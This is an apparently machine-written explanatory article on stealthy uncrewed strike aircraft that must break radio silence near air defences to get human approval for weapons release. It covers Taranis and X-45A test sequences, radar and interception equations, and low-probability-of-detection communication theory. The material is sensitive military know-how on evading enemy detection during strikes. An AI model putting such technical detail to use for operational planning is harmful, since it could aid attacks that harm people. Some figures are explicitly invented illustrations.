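# Breaking radio silence to request weapons release near a defended target

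## Silent aircraft and the human who must approve the strike

The shape and skin of a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft reflect so little radar energy that defenders detect it late or not at all. The aircraft loses some of that advantage whenever it transmits, because defenders can also detect its radio signals. If a person on the ground must approve each strike, the aircraft may have to transmit just as it nears the weapons that guard its target.

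AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016) reports that BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, showed this situation on three screens at the Farnborough air show in July 2016. In the display, an uncrewed aircraft takes off, avoids other traffic, sends its status to a ground station in a burst transmission (a message squeezed into a very short time on air) and refuels from a crewed tanker. Then it goes silent. It detects surface-to-air missile sites and compares their positions with data from an E-3, a crewed radar aircraft. It then renews contact with the ground station so that the mission commander can review the target and permit the attack. Typhoon fighters with heavier weapons are to follow through the gap in the air defences.

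To get a strike approved, the aircraft has to transmit within sensor range of missile sites, because the commander cannot otherwise see what it has found. The commander could instead give permission before the flight, which would let the aircraft stay silent, but then nobody would have looked at this particular target before the weapon was released. BAE's spokesman called the scenarios open to debate, and AIN expected another 15 years to pass before anyone flew them for real. Ten years later, stealthy aircraft of roughly this kind exist. Boeing's *MQ-28 stealth expands mission options for customers* (2026) reports radar tests on a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet built to fight alongside crewed ones.

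The conflict between staying silent and getting human approval to strike predates the display. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, included both demands in its 1998 *System Capability Document (SCD)* for a future uncrewed strike aircraft. DARPA wanted the aircraft to eliminate, reduce or mask its electronic emissions, so that defenders would have less chance of detecting, tracking or engaging it. It also required a human to authorise every lethal act beforehand.

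### Silence and radio links

Emissions control means limiting one's own radio and radar transmissions so that an enemy cannot use them to find the sender. Radio silence is its strictest form. An aircraft that maps a target with its own radar is emitting, even if it never sends anyone a message. A silent aircraft can still receive orders, warnings and new target data, because a receiver emits almost nothing a distant enemy could detect. But it cannot send a picture home and ask about it.

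A request can travel over a line-of-sight link or a satellite link. A line-of-sight link needs a clear path between two antennas, so over long distances the Earth itself blocks it. A textbook approximation puts the radio horizon, in kilometres, at 4.12 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. From 35,000 feet (about 10,700 metres), that gives roughly 425 kilometres to a station at sea level. Hills shorten this range, and so can the aircraft's own body in a turn, which the test team for Taranis, BAE's demonstrator, had to plan for. A satellite link passes through a relay in orbit to a station that may be on another continent. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Ride on the Ray*, line-of-sight control of a high-end strike drone is possible, but the drone's range almost guarantees that it will need a satellite.

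The X-45A, a Boeing demonstrator that made 64 flights between 2002 and 2005, was tested with both satellite and line-of-sight links. In December 2004 a pilot in California handed control of one aircraft to a colleague in Seattle, nearly 900 miles away, who sent it four changes of speed and altitude. SpaceNews reported that the test used a commercial satellite link. The following month the testers passed control of two aircraft between ground pilots by line of sight. Davis, an Air Force writer, reports in *‘Line of Sight’ test brings out tactical side of X-45A* that the second pilot played the part of someone close to the fighting but sat 100 feet from the main ground station.

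### What the human decides, and when

"Human control" of a strike can mean quite different things, and they make different demands on the radio.

Under the strictest arrangement, a person must send a message approving each attack before any weapon is released, so silence from the ground means no attack. Boeing planned the X-45 family on this basis. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward an Unmanned Bomber* (2005), software would find and pick out the target, but weapons release would always require human consent. The same article calls communications a possible Achilles' heel of the whole idea, and reports that the developers assumed the links, which would have to carry this consent, would be intermittent.

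Under supervision with a veto, the aircraft attacks unless someone stops it, rather than waiting for approval. This mostly doesn't remove the need to transmit, because a supervisor can veto only what they know about. The aircraft still has to report what it is about to do, and an enemy can intercept that report as easily as a request. Without the report, the supervisor has no practical way to use the veto. In the Boeing briefing *J-UCAS Multi-ship Coordinated Flight Testing at Edwards*, Wise (2004) promised an operator with "the ability to trump any system actions". That ability alone is a veto, but for weapons the programme asked for more than a veto.

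With prior authority, a person permits attacks on stated targets within stated limits before the aircraft goes silent, so the aircraft sends no request. DARPA left room for this in 1998, when it said that its future aircraft, "given prior consent", was to be capable of defending itself and engaging threats that popped up during the flight. This is a broad reading of consent, since it lets a person approve attacks on things that nobody has yet seen. In AFCEA's *Combat-Survivable Unmanned Aircraft Take Flight*, the programme's deputy manager expects a gradual move towards aircraft that operate within a set of rules of engagement, as people grow more comfortable with them. Prior authority removes the radio problem, but it is difficult to word the limits and to trust software to recognise when a target falls inside them.

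### The approval sequence in flight

Taranis, a British demonstrator about the size of a Hawk training jet, is the clearest public example of an aircraft designed to get human approval for each attack. It first flew in August 2013, at the Woomera range in South Australia. Before the aircraft was assembled, its project director said in AFCEA's *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring* that it was meant to find its own way to a target and contact people only once there, so they could verify the target and approve the attack. How much it sent would depend on the mission. It might transmit only when necessary, to save bandwidth or preserve secrecy, or, at the other extreme, stream live sensor data and ask for a decision.

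The test team later described the sequence as flown, and AIN's report allows a fairly full reconstruction:

1. *Detect.* Inside a box of airspace fixed beforehand, the aircraft navigates by itself while its sensor searches for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters.
2. *Match.* Software compares what the sensor picks up with criteria that people specified before the flight.
3. *Send an image.* On a match, the aircraft transmits a picture of the target to the ground station. This is the request.
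4. *Review.* The mission commander examines the picture and judges whether the target is valid.
5. *Reply.* Only if the commander approves does the aircraft go any further.
6. *Plan the attack.* The aircraft sets up its attack profile, meaning the path and timing that bring it to the release point. On Taranis the weapons release that followed was simulated.
7. *Assess the damage.* The aircraft gathers evidence of what the attack did.
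8. *Attack again*, if the first attempt fell short and the aircraft has authority for another.

The aircraft can detect and match the target and plan the attack in silence, provided its sensor does not emit, but it must transmit to send the image for approval. A second attack may require another request, which the aircraft would have to transmit near defenders alerted by the first explosion. AIN writes that Taranis "re-attacks if required and authorized", which leaves open whether the first approval could cover a second weapon.

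Taranis flew this procedure as part of a complete mission, from automatic taxi to automatic landing, in its second test phase over the winter of 2013–14. AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* quotes BAE's engineering director as saying at the time that the system could create its own path to the target but "seeks approval". In BAE Systems' *Taranis*, a leaflet from before the flights, the mission commander both verifies the target and authorises the simulated release. AIN understood that the British had no plans to drop a real weapon.

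On 18 April 2004, over a Navy test range at China Lake in California, an operator sent the X-45A three commands: target confirmation, arm, and cleared to release. DARPA's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004) reports that once the operator had authorised release and the aircraft had determined that it was within range, it opened its bay and dropped an inert 250-pound guided bomb from 35,000 feet, and that the bomb landed within a few feet of the target. The operator therefore gave approval before the release point, and the aircraft timed the release. This matters for a silent aircraft because it need not exchange messages in the same place where it releases the weapon. The month before, the X-45A had also sent its operator a radar image, though a stored one (Boeing, 2004).

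The later flights added threats that appeared without warning. On 28 October 2004 the testers simulated a new ground threat in the X-45A's path. According to Boeing (2004), the aircraft worked out a revised route, sent it to the pilot-operator and followed it only after that person approved the detour. The software seems to have had more freedom by the following summer. In Boeing's (2005) account of the aircraft's 52nd flight, the X-45A made its own plan to stay out of range of several simulated missile sites, attacked a simulated target and assessed the damage. Boeing does not mention a separate approval of the new route.

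The X-45A tests first included attacks on pop-up targets in February 2005. Two aircraft on patrol received an alert about a target, compared position, fuel and notional weapons, and settled which of them should attack. The pilot on the ground then consented to the attack on a simulated anti-aircraft site. Afterwards, a disguised second simulated threat emerged, and the other aircraft "destroyed" it. This account comes from the Air Force Flight Test Center's retrospective *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test*. Its finer details deserve some caution because it places the April 2004 bomb drop at a different test range from the one DARPA named the day after the drop. It mentions the pilot's consent to the first attack but not whether the pilot consented to the second.

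In the final exercise, in August 2005, two X-45As planned a route into a 30-by-60-mile area and flew it after the pilot approved it. They avoided a simulated pop-up threat and determined which aircraft was better placed to attack the higher-priority target. Boeing reported that they simulated the weapon drop after the pilot had authorised that as well. The software also had to distinguish off-limits targets from permitted ones, according to DefenceTalk's *X-45A J-UCAS Completes Test Flight Program*, a reprint of DARPA's announcement.

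The two demonstrators are described in similar terms, but the human gave approval at different stages. On Taranis, the commander judged a picture of the target before the aircraft planned its attack. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* describes the reverse order for the 2005 X-45A flights, in which the software planned the attack and the pilot-operator then checked the plan. Someone approving a picture decides whether the target is a proper one to attack. Approving a plan also means judging which aircraft should attack and how, so the human has more to check and more information probably has to be sent by radio. The public descriptions are not detailed enough to show how strictly this difference held in practice.

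### What the test flights left out

The manager of the Taranis flight tests listed a "benign electromagnetic environment" among Woomera's attractions. For a test engineer, this chiefly means little interference on the links that a new uncrewed aircraft depends on. It also means that the flights showed only that an aircraft could find a target, send an image and wait for an answer under easy conditions. They did not test how much sending the image would have exposed the aircraft to an enemy who was listening. BAE said that the second phase flew in full stealth configuration, with some conventional antennas replaced by variants designed to control the aircraft's signature. Such antennas reflect less of an enemy's radar, but they do not make transmissions undetectable.

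A third phase of Taranis flights ended in August 2015, but the Ministry of Defence did not allow the team to discuss it. If Britain has measured how much risk a request for weapons release adds when an enemy is listening, it has not published the result.

The same seems largely true of the X-45A, though the evidence is less direct. Before choosing a builder, DARPA decided that stealth and self-defence were not primary aims of the demonstration, and in *Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Advanced Technology Demonstration* (1998) it told bidders to leave radar-absorbing materials off the test aircraft. According to AFCEA, the signature treatments would go on a larger successor. Demonstrations of aircraft with a representative communications suite were due to start in about 2007, but the Air Force dropped the X-45 in March 2006. In *Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS)* (2004), the Pentagon's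 testing office classed the X-45A flights as risk reduction and noted that planning for an operational assessment had barely begun.

The simulated missile sites in these flights tested how the aircraft reacted to an enemy's signals. DARPA's and Boeing's releases don't describe any test in which a ground receiver searched for the aircraft's own signals. Neither those releases nor AIN's reports on Taranis include how long the operator took over each decision or whether anyone ever refused a request. In the Taranis tests, eleven people staffed the ground station for a single aircraft, five of them specialists in its subsystems.

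### Fixed, mobile and newly found targets

Many strikes don't require the aircraft to break radio silence for approval, because the target is fixed. A commander can study a bridge or runway for days, approve the attack before take-off and load the target's position into the flight plan. Tirpak (2002), in *Heavyweight Contender*, reports that the US Air Force Secretary made this case for a large uncrewed bomber, arguing that bombers typically attack fixed targets, which are easy to program. The information behind an early approval can still become outdated even if the location doesn't change, because a building can fill with people overnight.

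The commander may know before take-off that a mobile target, such as a missile launcher on a truck, exists and roughly where it operates. Approval to strike a particular spot is of little use, because the launcher may have left. A newly found target is harder still because it was not on any target list. The aircraft's sensor detects it in flight, before any person has judged what it is.

Air defences contain many targets of the last two kinds, which is a problem for an aircraft whose main job is to destroy those defences. DARPA's 1998 solicitation cited intelligence projections that air defences would become more mobile as other countries learned from the 1991 Gulf War. The Air Force's 2002 plans followed the same division, with a first operational model that would attack known, heavily defended sites and a later one that would orbit the battlefield and strike new threats as they appeared.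 An operator would still have to consent to each weapons release from either model.

Policy can also require a release request when the target does not make one necessary. In the August 2005 exercise, the radars and launchers were "pre-identified", so a commander could in principle have approved the attacks before takeoff, but the pilot still authorised them during the flight.

A target's group depends on how much the human knew about it at the last contact. A truck-mounted launcher that has not moved for a week, and that a satellite photographed this morning, is nearly a fixed target for this purpose. A concrete radar station that nobody had noticed is a new one. A silent aircraft can still receive, so a commander who learns of a launcher's new position from another source can approve the attack and send the approval without a request, but will not know whether it arrived. BAE's display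 may have been such a case, because if the E-3's data already showed the missile sites, the commander had something to judge before the aircraft broke silence. The aircraft has to request approval only when the rules require a human decision on this particular target and the aircraft alone has seen it.

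## Why transmitting is most dangerous close to the target

An aircraft that is the only one to have seen a target has usually come fairly close to it. As it nears the defences, its radar echo and its radio transmissions both reach them more strongly, but they strengthen at very different rates.

### Echoes and transmissions

A radar pulse spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance the same energy covers four times the area, so the power that reaches the aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The aircraft reflects a little of that power, and the reflection spreads out in the same way on the journey back. The two losses multiply, and the echo therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance. For a radar that uses one antenna in both directions, the textbook equation is

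$$P_{\text{echo}} = \frac{P_r\, G_r^2\, \lambda^2\, \sigma}{(4\pi)^3 R^4}$$

Here P_r is the radar's transmitted power, G_r is its antenna gain (how strongly the antenna concentrates energy in one direction), λ is the wavelength and R is the distance. The aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, is an area that expresses how much of the pulse the aircraft reflects back to the radar, and stealth design aims to reduce it.

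A transmission makes the journey only once:

$$P_{\text{intercepted}} = \frac{P_a\, G_a\, G_e\, \lambda^2}{(4\pi)^2 R^2}$$

P_a is the power of the aircraft's transmitter, G_a is the gain of its antenna in the direction of the enemy receiver, and G_e is the gain of the receiver's antenna. The equation has no σ term, so the shaping and coatings that shrink the aircraft's echo do not hide its transmissions.

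Suppose the aircraft approaches a site with both a radar and a receiver, closing from 200 kilometres to 50. The distance falls by a factor of 4, so the intercepted power rises by a factor of 16 and the radar echo by a factor of 256. At 25 kilometres, they are 64 and 4,096 times their values at 200 kilometres.

Because of the same exponents, an aircraft needs a large reduction in its radar signature to get much closer undetected. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999), reducing the frontal signature tenfold cuts the distance at which a radar detects the aircraft by 44 per cent, as the fourth-power law predicts. Halving that distance takes a sixteenfold reduction. Reducing transmitted power has a greater effect, since radiating a tenth as much towards a receiver cuts the interception distance by 68 per cent. But the aircraft cannot reduce its power indefinitely,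 because the message still has to reach the commander.

A stealthy aircraft with an ordinary radio may therefore give itself away far beyond the range at which radar would detect it. Paone, in *AFMC team works to improve communication between new fighters, bomber*, quotes the head of a US Air Force networking division as saying, "As soon as I talk, I give myself away." He was talking about voice radio, and his office was working on a data link that would be harder to detect. The remark is too strong as a general rule, because interception also depends on where the enemy's receivers are, where the antenna points and how long the message lasts.

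### Why altitude matters

Both equations assume a clear path between the aircraft and the enemy's antenna. Against a station at sea level, only the aircraft's height sets the radio horizon. A raised antenna has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add:

$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2})$$

with d in kilometres and the heights in metres. The constant allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly around the Earth. An aircraft at 10,700 metres is above the horizon for a receiver on a 25-metre mast up to about 447 kilometres away. At 100 metres, the same aircraft drops below that receiver's horizon beyond about 62 kilometres. If the enemy puts the receiver in an aircraft at 9,000 metres, the low flyer is back in view from more than 430 kilometres.

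Height also helps the aircraft's own communications. The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Platform Considerations* (1996) puts the radio horizon from 65,000 feet at over 300 nautical miles (more than 550 kilometres). It treats the reach of sensors and communication links as the main reason to fly high, with survivability second. But a circle of that radius covers nearly a million square kilometres, about the area of Egypt, and an enemy receiver anywhere inside it has a line of sight to the aircraft. Whether the receiver detects a transmission then depends on power and distance.

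An aircraft that flies low to escape these receivers usually loses line of sight to its own distant ground station too, though it may still be able to reach a satellite. The danger near the target increases abruptly for a low-flying aircraft, because the ground receivers there come over the horizon only in the last few tens of kilometres.

### What a detection costs

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, 200 kilometres from its target, is more than 13 minutes away and could be heading for any of a dozen places. At 50 kilometres it is just over three minutes away and has far fewer possible targets. It may already be within range of some of the defenders' missiles, with their crews on alert. A transmission that warns the defenders can also ruin the attack without leading to any harm to the aircraft, because the crew of a truck-mounted launcher may drive away.

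Early detection is also dangerous, since it gives the defenders more time to organise. An aircraft detected at 200 kilometres can still turn back, but only if someone realises that it has been found, and a passive receiver emits nothing to show that it has intercepted a message. Close detection is worse mainly because the defenders can act on it at once.

*The Radar Game* divides air defence into detection, engagement and kill, and the defender has to complete all three. In one of its simulations, an aircraft attacks a capital city ringed by overlapping missile systems. A conventional aircraft flying at 25,000 feet spent 29 minutes in danger of a valid missile shot, and detections spiked over the target. An aircraft with reduced radar reflections from every side spent about eight minutes in danger and became vulnerable only very near the target, where radars still made about 14 detections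 that could have led to a shot.

These figures come from a simplified, unclassified model that counted opportunities to shoot rather than aircraft lost, and that covered radar but not intercepted messages. Still, they suggest that stealth limits the danger to a few minutes around the target. An aircraft that asks for approval during those minutes gives the defenders a second way to find it just as their radar is starting to detect it.

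### From a detection to a track

Defenders can rarely fire a missile on the basis of one brief detection. To guide the missile, they generally need a track, a series of measurements good enough to predict where the aircraft will be. The War Zone's *The RQ-180 Drone Will Emerge From The Shadows* notes that for most stealthy aircraft, the distance at which a radar can occasionally detect the aircraft is very different from the distance at which a defender can engage it.

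An intercepted message gives defenders only a rough idea of where the aircraft is. A single receiver typically measures the signal's direction but not the sender's distance. Two receivers in different places can estimate a position from where their bearings cross, but at 100 kilometres a one-degree error shifts a bearing by about 1.7 kilometres. The aircraft also keeps moving, and at 250 metres per second it could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of the estimated position a minute later, an area of about 700 square kilometres.

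That is still a much smaller area for a radar crew to search than the whole sky. They can concentrate on it and may pick up an echo that they would otherwise have missed or dismissed as clutter. *Unmanned Tactical Air Vehicles* (Lzqham and Zanker, 1997) describes well-coordinated defences in which long-range surveillance passes target information to the missile units. In such a network, the receiver that intercepts the request need not be near the launcher that uses the information. Transmitting again increases the risk, because it gives the defenders a second position and lets them estimate course and speed.

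### When a late transmission adds little risk

The interception equation uses the distance to the enemy's receiver, which may not be at the target. If an aircraft passes 30 kilometres from a receiver near the border and transmits only when it is 150 kilometres past the receiver, the intercepted power is 25 times lower than at the closest point. However, an attacker may not know where the receivers are, because they emit nothing.

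Antenna direction can matter more than distance. Suppose the aircraft points its antenna at a satellite, and the signal leaking towards an enemy receiver is 100 times weaker than the main beam. At 50 kilometres, the receiver gets about a sixth of the power it would get at 200 kilometres with the beam pointed straight at it. Narrow links to nearby aircraft are appealing partly for the same reason.

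Another objection is that the defenders may already have found the aircraft. Kostis (2025), in *The Future of Stealth Military Doctrine*, argues that no aircraft can approach an air defence undetected forever, because at some distance radar will pick up its echo, however small its cross-section. As the aircraft gets closer, the echo strengthens much faster than the intercepted signal, so radar should eventually become the bigger problem. A request sent after that point reveals little that the defenders don't already know.

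Combat experience only partly supports this. *The Radar Game* reports that F-117s, the first operational stealth aircraft, flew 1,297 sorties in the 1991 Gulf War without a loss, many of them against the most heavily defended targets. Less than two months after the article appeared, a Yugoslav missile battery shot one down. The F-117 record also provides little evidence about requests for weapons release because, according to The War Zone, its pilots had almost no two-way voice communication once they had prepared the aircraft for stealthy flight. They relied on a plan that could be hours or days old.

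Numbers make the objection easier to judge. Let p be the chance that radar has already found the aircraft and q the chance that the enemy intercepts its request. If these events are independent, the chance that the request alone gives the aircraft away is q(1 − p). The figures below are invented, and "harm" is a rough weight from 0 to 1 for how much damage a detection does at a given distance.

| Distance to target | Radar has found it (p) | Enemy intercepts request (q) | Request alone reveals it | Harm if found | Added harm |
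|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 2% | 20% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 100 km | 10% | 40% | 36% | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 50 km | 40% | 60% | 36% | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 25 km | 90% | 80% | 8% | 0.9 | 0.07 |

The request is easiest to intercept at 25 kilometres but does the most additional harm at 50. This depends heavily on how good the stealth is, because an aircraft that hides better from radar loses more by transmitting late. If radar has only a 50 per cent chance of having found the aircraft by 25 kilometres, the added harm there rises to 0.36, and the closest point is again the worst place to transmit.

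Detection is also a matter of degree. Kostis points out that the B-2 stealth bomber reflects very little at the short wavelengths of X-band radars but considerably more at the metre-long wavelengths of some others. Long-wave radars generally give a coarser position, so the defenders may know that something is there without being able to shoot at it. Transmitting is still a serious risk for an aircraft detected this way, because an intercepted message could confirm that a doubtful echo is real. A missile crew that already has a firm track would learn much less from the message.

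The aircraft's own sensor may have given it away before it transmits a request for weapons release. The British researchers Lzqham and Zanker argued that there was little point in spending heavily on radar stealth for an uncrewed aircraft that would use an imaging radar or a jammer, because it would be highly detectable whenever it transmitted. By the same reasoning, an aircraft that has just mapped its target by radar adds less risk by sending the image home. The argument is weaker for newer radars designed to be harder to intercept, and it doesn't apply to an aircraft that found its target with a passive camera. Despite the risk of detection, they still concluded that an armed uncrewed aircraft must carry a two-way link, since someone would most likely have to confirm the target visually.

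Opening the weapons bay can also expose the aircraft, because the open doors and the cavity behind them disrupt its smooth shape and can enlarge its radar echo for a few seconds. The explosion that follows ends any surprise. But the request for weapons release comes earlier, by at least the time it takes to get an answer, so the attacker can lose minutes of surprise by making it. If the commander refuses, the bay never opens and only the request has exposed the aircraft.

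### Why the reply costs less than the request

A receiver emits very little, mostly through leakage. Many designs generate a weak internal signal to process the incoming one, and some of it escapes through the antenna. Suppose the leak is a billionth of a watt and the aircraft's transmitter radiates ten watts. Under the inverse-square law, an enemy who could detect the transmitter at 400 kilometres would have to come within four metres to detect the leak.

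The reply exposes the aircraft very little. It comes from a ground station or satellite that can use plenty of power, and if it covers a wide area, an enemy who intercepts it does not learn where in that area the aircraft is. It can also be short, because it needs to carry little more than an approval or refusal and proof that it is genuine. The aircraft's request is riskier to send, and it is also longer if it has to include a picture.

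Link 16, the standard data link of US and NATO aircraft, is omnidirectional, so a sender cannot point the signal away from the enemy. It also uses a frequency that enemy signals intelligence can easily pick up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-22 and the F-35 Are Struggling to Talk to Each Other* (2018). At the time, the F-22 stealth fighter could receive Link 16 data but not transmit it. Tyndall Air Force Base, in a description that promotes its aircraft, says that controllers send text messages to the F-22 over Link 16, and that its pilot can receive the locations of threats and return "without being seen or heard". An approval to attack could reach the pilot in much the same way.

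Because the F-22 also stayed silent, other aircraft could not see its position on the network and had to establish it through several radio calls before they could fire. The Air Force budgeted $41.7 million in fiscal 2017 for a programme to let it transmit. *F-22A*, a 2021 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that restrictions from the US civil aviation regulator prohibited use of the new capability.

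The F-35, another stealth fighter, could already transmit on Link 16, but its users were selective about where they used it. FlightGlobal reports a scheme in which F-35s inside defended airspace pass data back along a chain of stealthier links, and only the last aircraft, outside the threat zone, transmits it over Link 16.

The reply adds little risk only if the aircraft can stay silent after receiving it. If the commander wants confirmation that the approval arrived, the aircraft has to transmit again when it is closer to the target.

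## How short a request can be

The shortest useful request uses numbers and codes to give the target's position, its class (a missile launcher, say), the software's confidence in that class, the proposed weapon and any signs of civilians nearby. Two 32-bit numbers can fix a point on the Earth's surface to within about a centimetre, far more precisely than the aircraft's sensor can measure it. One byte can distinguish 256 classes of target, and another can hold the confidence. The longest item may well be the authentication code, which proves the message is genuine. With that code and error-correction bits, the request comes to perhaps 200 bytes.

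Pictures are much larger. A message's time on air is its length in bits divided by the link's data rate. The table uses round, invented sizes, a link of 1 megabit per second and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second.

| Request | Size | Time on air | Distance flown meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in numbers and codes | 200 bytes | 1.6 milliseconds | 0.4 m |
| Small picture cropped to the target | 1,250 bytes | 10 milliseconds | 2.5 m |
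| One full still image | 100 kilobytes | 0.8 seconds | 200 m |
| Ten seconds of video at 2 megabits per second | 2.5 megabytes | 20 seconds | 5 km |

On this link the video takes twice as long to send as it took to record, so the aircraft could not stream it live.

The radar image that the X-45A sent its operator in March 2004 already had to fit a limited link. Davis reports in *X-45A successfully releases inert weapon* that the flight tested whether the aircraft could send the image "within time and bandwidth constraints". Bandwidth is the width of the frequency band a signal occupies, and it limits the data rate. The article gives no figure for either constraint, but it mentions that a rehearsal three days earlier had helped the team configure the communications software.

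### What a burst transmission gains

A faster link shortens all these times, but the aircraft pays for the speed in bandwidth or in power. Claude Shannon's textbook formula for the highest reliable data rate is

$$C = W \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where W is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the receiver. With W fixed, going from one bit per second per hertz to two takes three times the power, and going to four takes fifteen times. A burst transmission is therefore brief but either strong or wide.

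Brevity helps because detection takes time. *LPD Communication* (2019), where LPD stands for "low probability of detection", models a listener who tests the incoming signal continuously. The listener eventually detects any sender who keeps transmitting at a steady power, but always after some delay, so a sender who stops soon enough can finish first. A short burst also gives the enemy less time to turn an antenna towards it and measure its direction. Brevity helps less against a receiver that already covers the whole band and every direction, and that records signals for later analysis.

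Splitting a long message into several bursts lowers the overall risk of interception only if the risk per burst falls far enough. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Location Transmitter and UAV-Aided Warden Based LEO Satellite Covert Communication Systems*, studied this with the roles reversed, with a person on the ground sending an unauthorised message to a satellite while an uncrewed aircraft hunts for the sender. Smaller pieces were each less likely to be detected, but sending more of them gave the hunter more chances. Suppose a single long transmission carries a 20 per cent risk of interception. Ten independent pieces carry a combined risk of 26 per cent if the risk is 3 per cent each, and 18 per cent if it is 2 per cent each. In this example, splitting helps only if the risk per piece is below about 2.2 per cent.

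### Interception as a statistical test

A receiver always picks up noise from the sky, the ground and its own electronics, and the strength of that noise fluctuates. An enemy looking for the aircraft's transmission has to decide whether the receiver is picking up noise alone or noise plus a signal.

The enemy can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a decision that someone is transmitting when nobody is, and a missed detection is the opposite. Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces the misses but increases the false alarms, which cost the defenders something too, because crews waste time on empty sky. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a miss. Someone who ignores the receiver and guesses at random gets α + β = 1. A transmission counts as covert if even the best possible test does hardly better than that:

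$$\alpha + \beta \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

where ε is a small number that the sender chooses. With ε = 0.1, an enemy who accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time will miss at least 85 per cent of transmissions. Encryption doesn't help here, because it hides only the content of a message and leaves the signal as easy to detect as before.

### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) calculates how much a sender can transmit under this condition. AWGN is additive white Gaussian noise, the standard model of random radio noise. The paper counts in channel uses, each of which is one opportunity to send a symbol. The number available, n, is roughly the bandwidth in hertz multiplied by the time in seconds.

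An informal version of the argument appears in an overview by Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*. Over n channel uses, noise of average power σ² adds up to about nσ². That total varies by chance, typically by an amount proportional to √n. To stay hidden, the sender's own total power has to fit inside this variation, so it too can grow only as √n, and the power per use has to shrink as 1/√n. For very faint signals, the information carried per use is proportional to the power. Multiplying n uses by something proportional to 1/√n gives

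$$B = L\sqrt{n}$$

where B is the number of hidden bits and L is a constant that depends on the accepted risk and on the two receivers. Four times the message needs sixteen times the channel uses. The still image in the first table is 500 times as long as the short report, so hiding it equally well takes 250,000 times as many uses. A sender who exceeds the limit by a growing margin is either detected almost surely or sends too faintly for the friendly receiver to decode the message reliably.

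The 2012 proof also allows a rough estimate of L, about 2εr, where r is how many times higher the signal-to-noise ratio is at the friendly receiver than at the enemy's. If ε is 0.1 and r is 5, L is about 1. The times below assume an L of 1 and a signal spread over 100 megahertz.

| Request | Bits | Channel uses needed | Time on air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in numbers and codes | 1,600 | 2.6 million | 26 milliseconds |
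| Cropped picture | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 second |
| Full still image | 800,000 | 640 billion | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Ten seconds of video | 20 million | 400 trillion | 46 days |

With these numbers, the aircraft can hide a short report but not a full image. The result is very sensitive to r because the number of uses needed falls with the square of r. If a narrow beam made r a hundred times larger, the image would take 0.64 seconds. But the aircraft can't measure r without knowing where the enemy's receivers are.

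Hiding a signal in noise also conflicts with sending it as a short burst, because a fainter signal takes longer to carry the same message. A wider band reduces this conflict, since the number of channel uses depends on bandwidth as well as time. Spread-spectrum radios therefore use a band much wider than the message needs. Some multiply the message by a fast, random-looking sequence that spreads its power across the band, and the friendly receiver uses the same secret sequence to recover it. Others hop between frequencies in a secret order. The square-root law still applies to both methods, but a wide band gives the aircraft many channel uses in a short time.

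### What the law assumes

The theorem holds under conditions that a flight near a defended target may not meet.

- The noise at both receivers is Gaussian and its average power stays constant.
- The sender and the friendly receiver share a secret that the enemy lacks. In one practical scheme the secret is longer than the message itself, so someone would have to load it before take-off.
- The sender knows a minimum level for the noise in the enemy's receiver. Bash and his co-authors suggest the thermal noise of the best receiver available. Without such a minimum, the hidden message has to grow more slowly than √n.
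- The message is long, because the law describes what happens as n becomes very large.

Some of the other assumptions favour the enemy. The proof assumes the listener knows the sender's power, how the sender builds the signal and exactly when any transmission would begin. Real listeners usually know less, and one who is unsure of the normal noise level may miss much more than the law allows. The table of hiding times is therefore cautious. An aircraft could send a full image in under a second and go unnoticed, but with no mathematical guarantee.

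### When the enemy does not know the time

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014), in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, dropped the assumption that the listener knows when to listen. They divide time into T slots of n channel uses each. The sender picks one slot at random, in secret, and either uses it or stays silent. The number of hidden bits then grows as

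$$\sqrt{n \log T}$$

up to a ceiling proportional to n. The gain arises because the enemy has to watch every slot. Noise alone will produce a high reading in at least one of many slots, so the enemy must raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and a somewhat stronger signal can pass under it. Unless T is enormous, the friendly receiver doesn't need to know the slot in advance either.

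The sender loses some of this advantage when the defenders expect an attack. If they think a request could come in any second of a day, T is 86,400. If jamming or an explosion leads them to expect it within the next minute, T is 60, and by the formula the sender can hide about 40 per cent fewer bits in the same slot. The formula's constants are too loose to support an exact figure, but the number of bits does fall. The aircraft also can't choose its slot freely, because it sends a request when it finds a target. That tends to happen near things worth attacking, as a defender can guess.

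An aircraft is also less protected when the defenders already expect it to transmit. If they are 90 per cent sure that an aircraft is transmitting nearby, they can declare an alarm without consulting the receiver and be wrong only one time in ten. Bash and colleagues show that the square-root law still holds in this case, but it only guarantees that the receiver adds little to what the defenders already believed. It does not protect an aircraft whose attack they have predicted by other means.

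### A test on cables

For more than a decade after the theorem, experiments on the law used only optical links. Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*, ran the first one at radio frequencies. They connected four radios with shielded cables: a sender, a friendly receiver, a listener and a noise generator. The sender transmitted for eight different durations between about 0.5 and 5.6 seconds, with a thousand trials at each.

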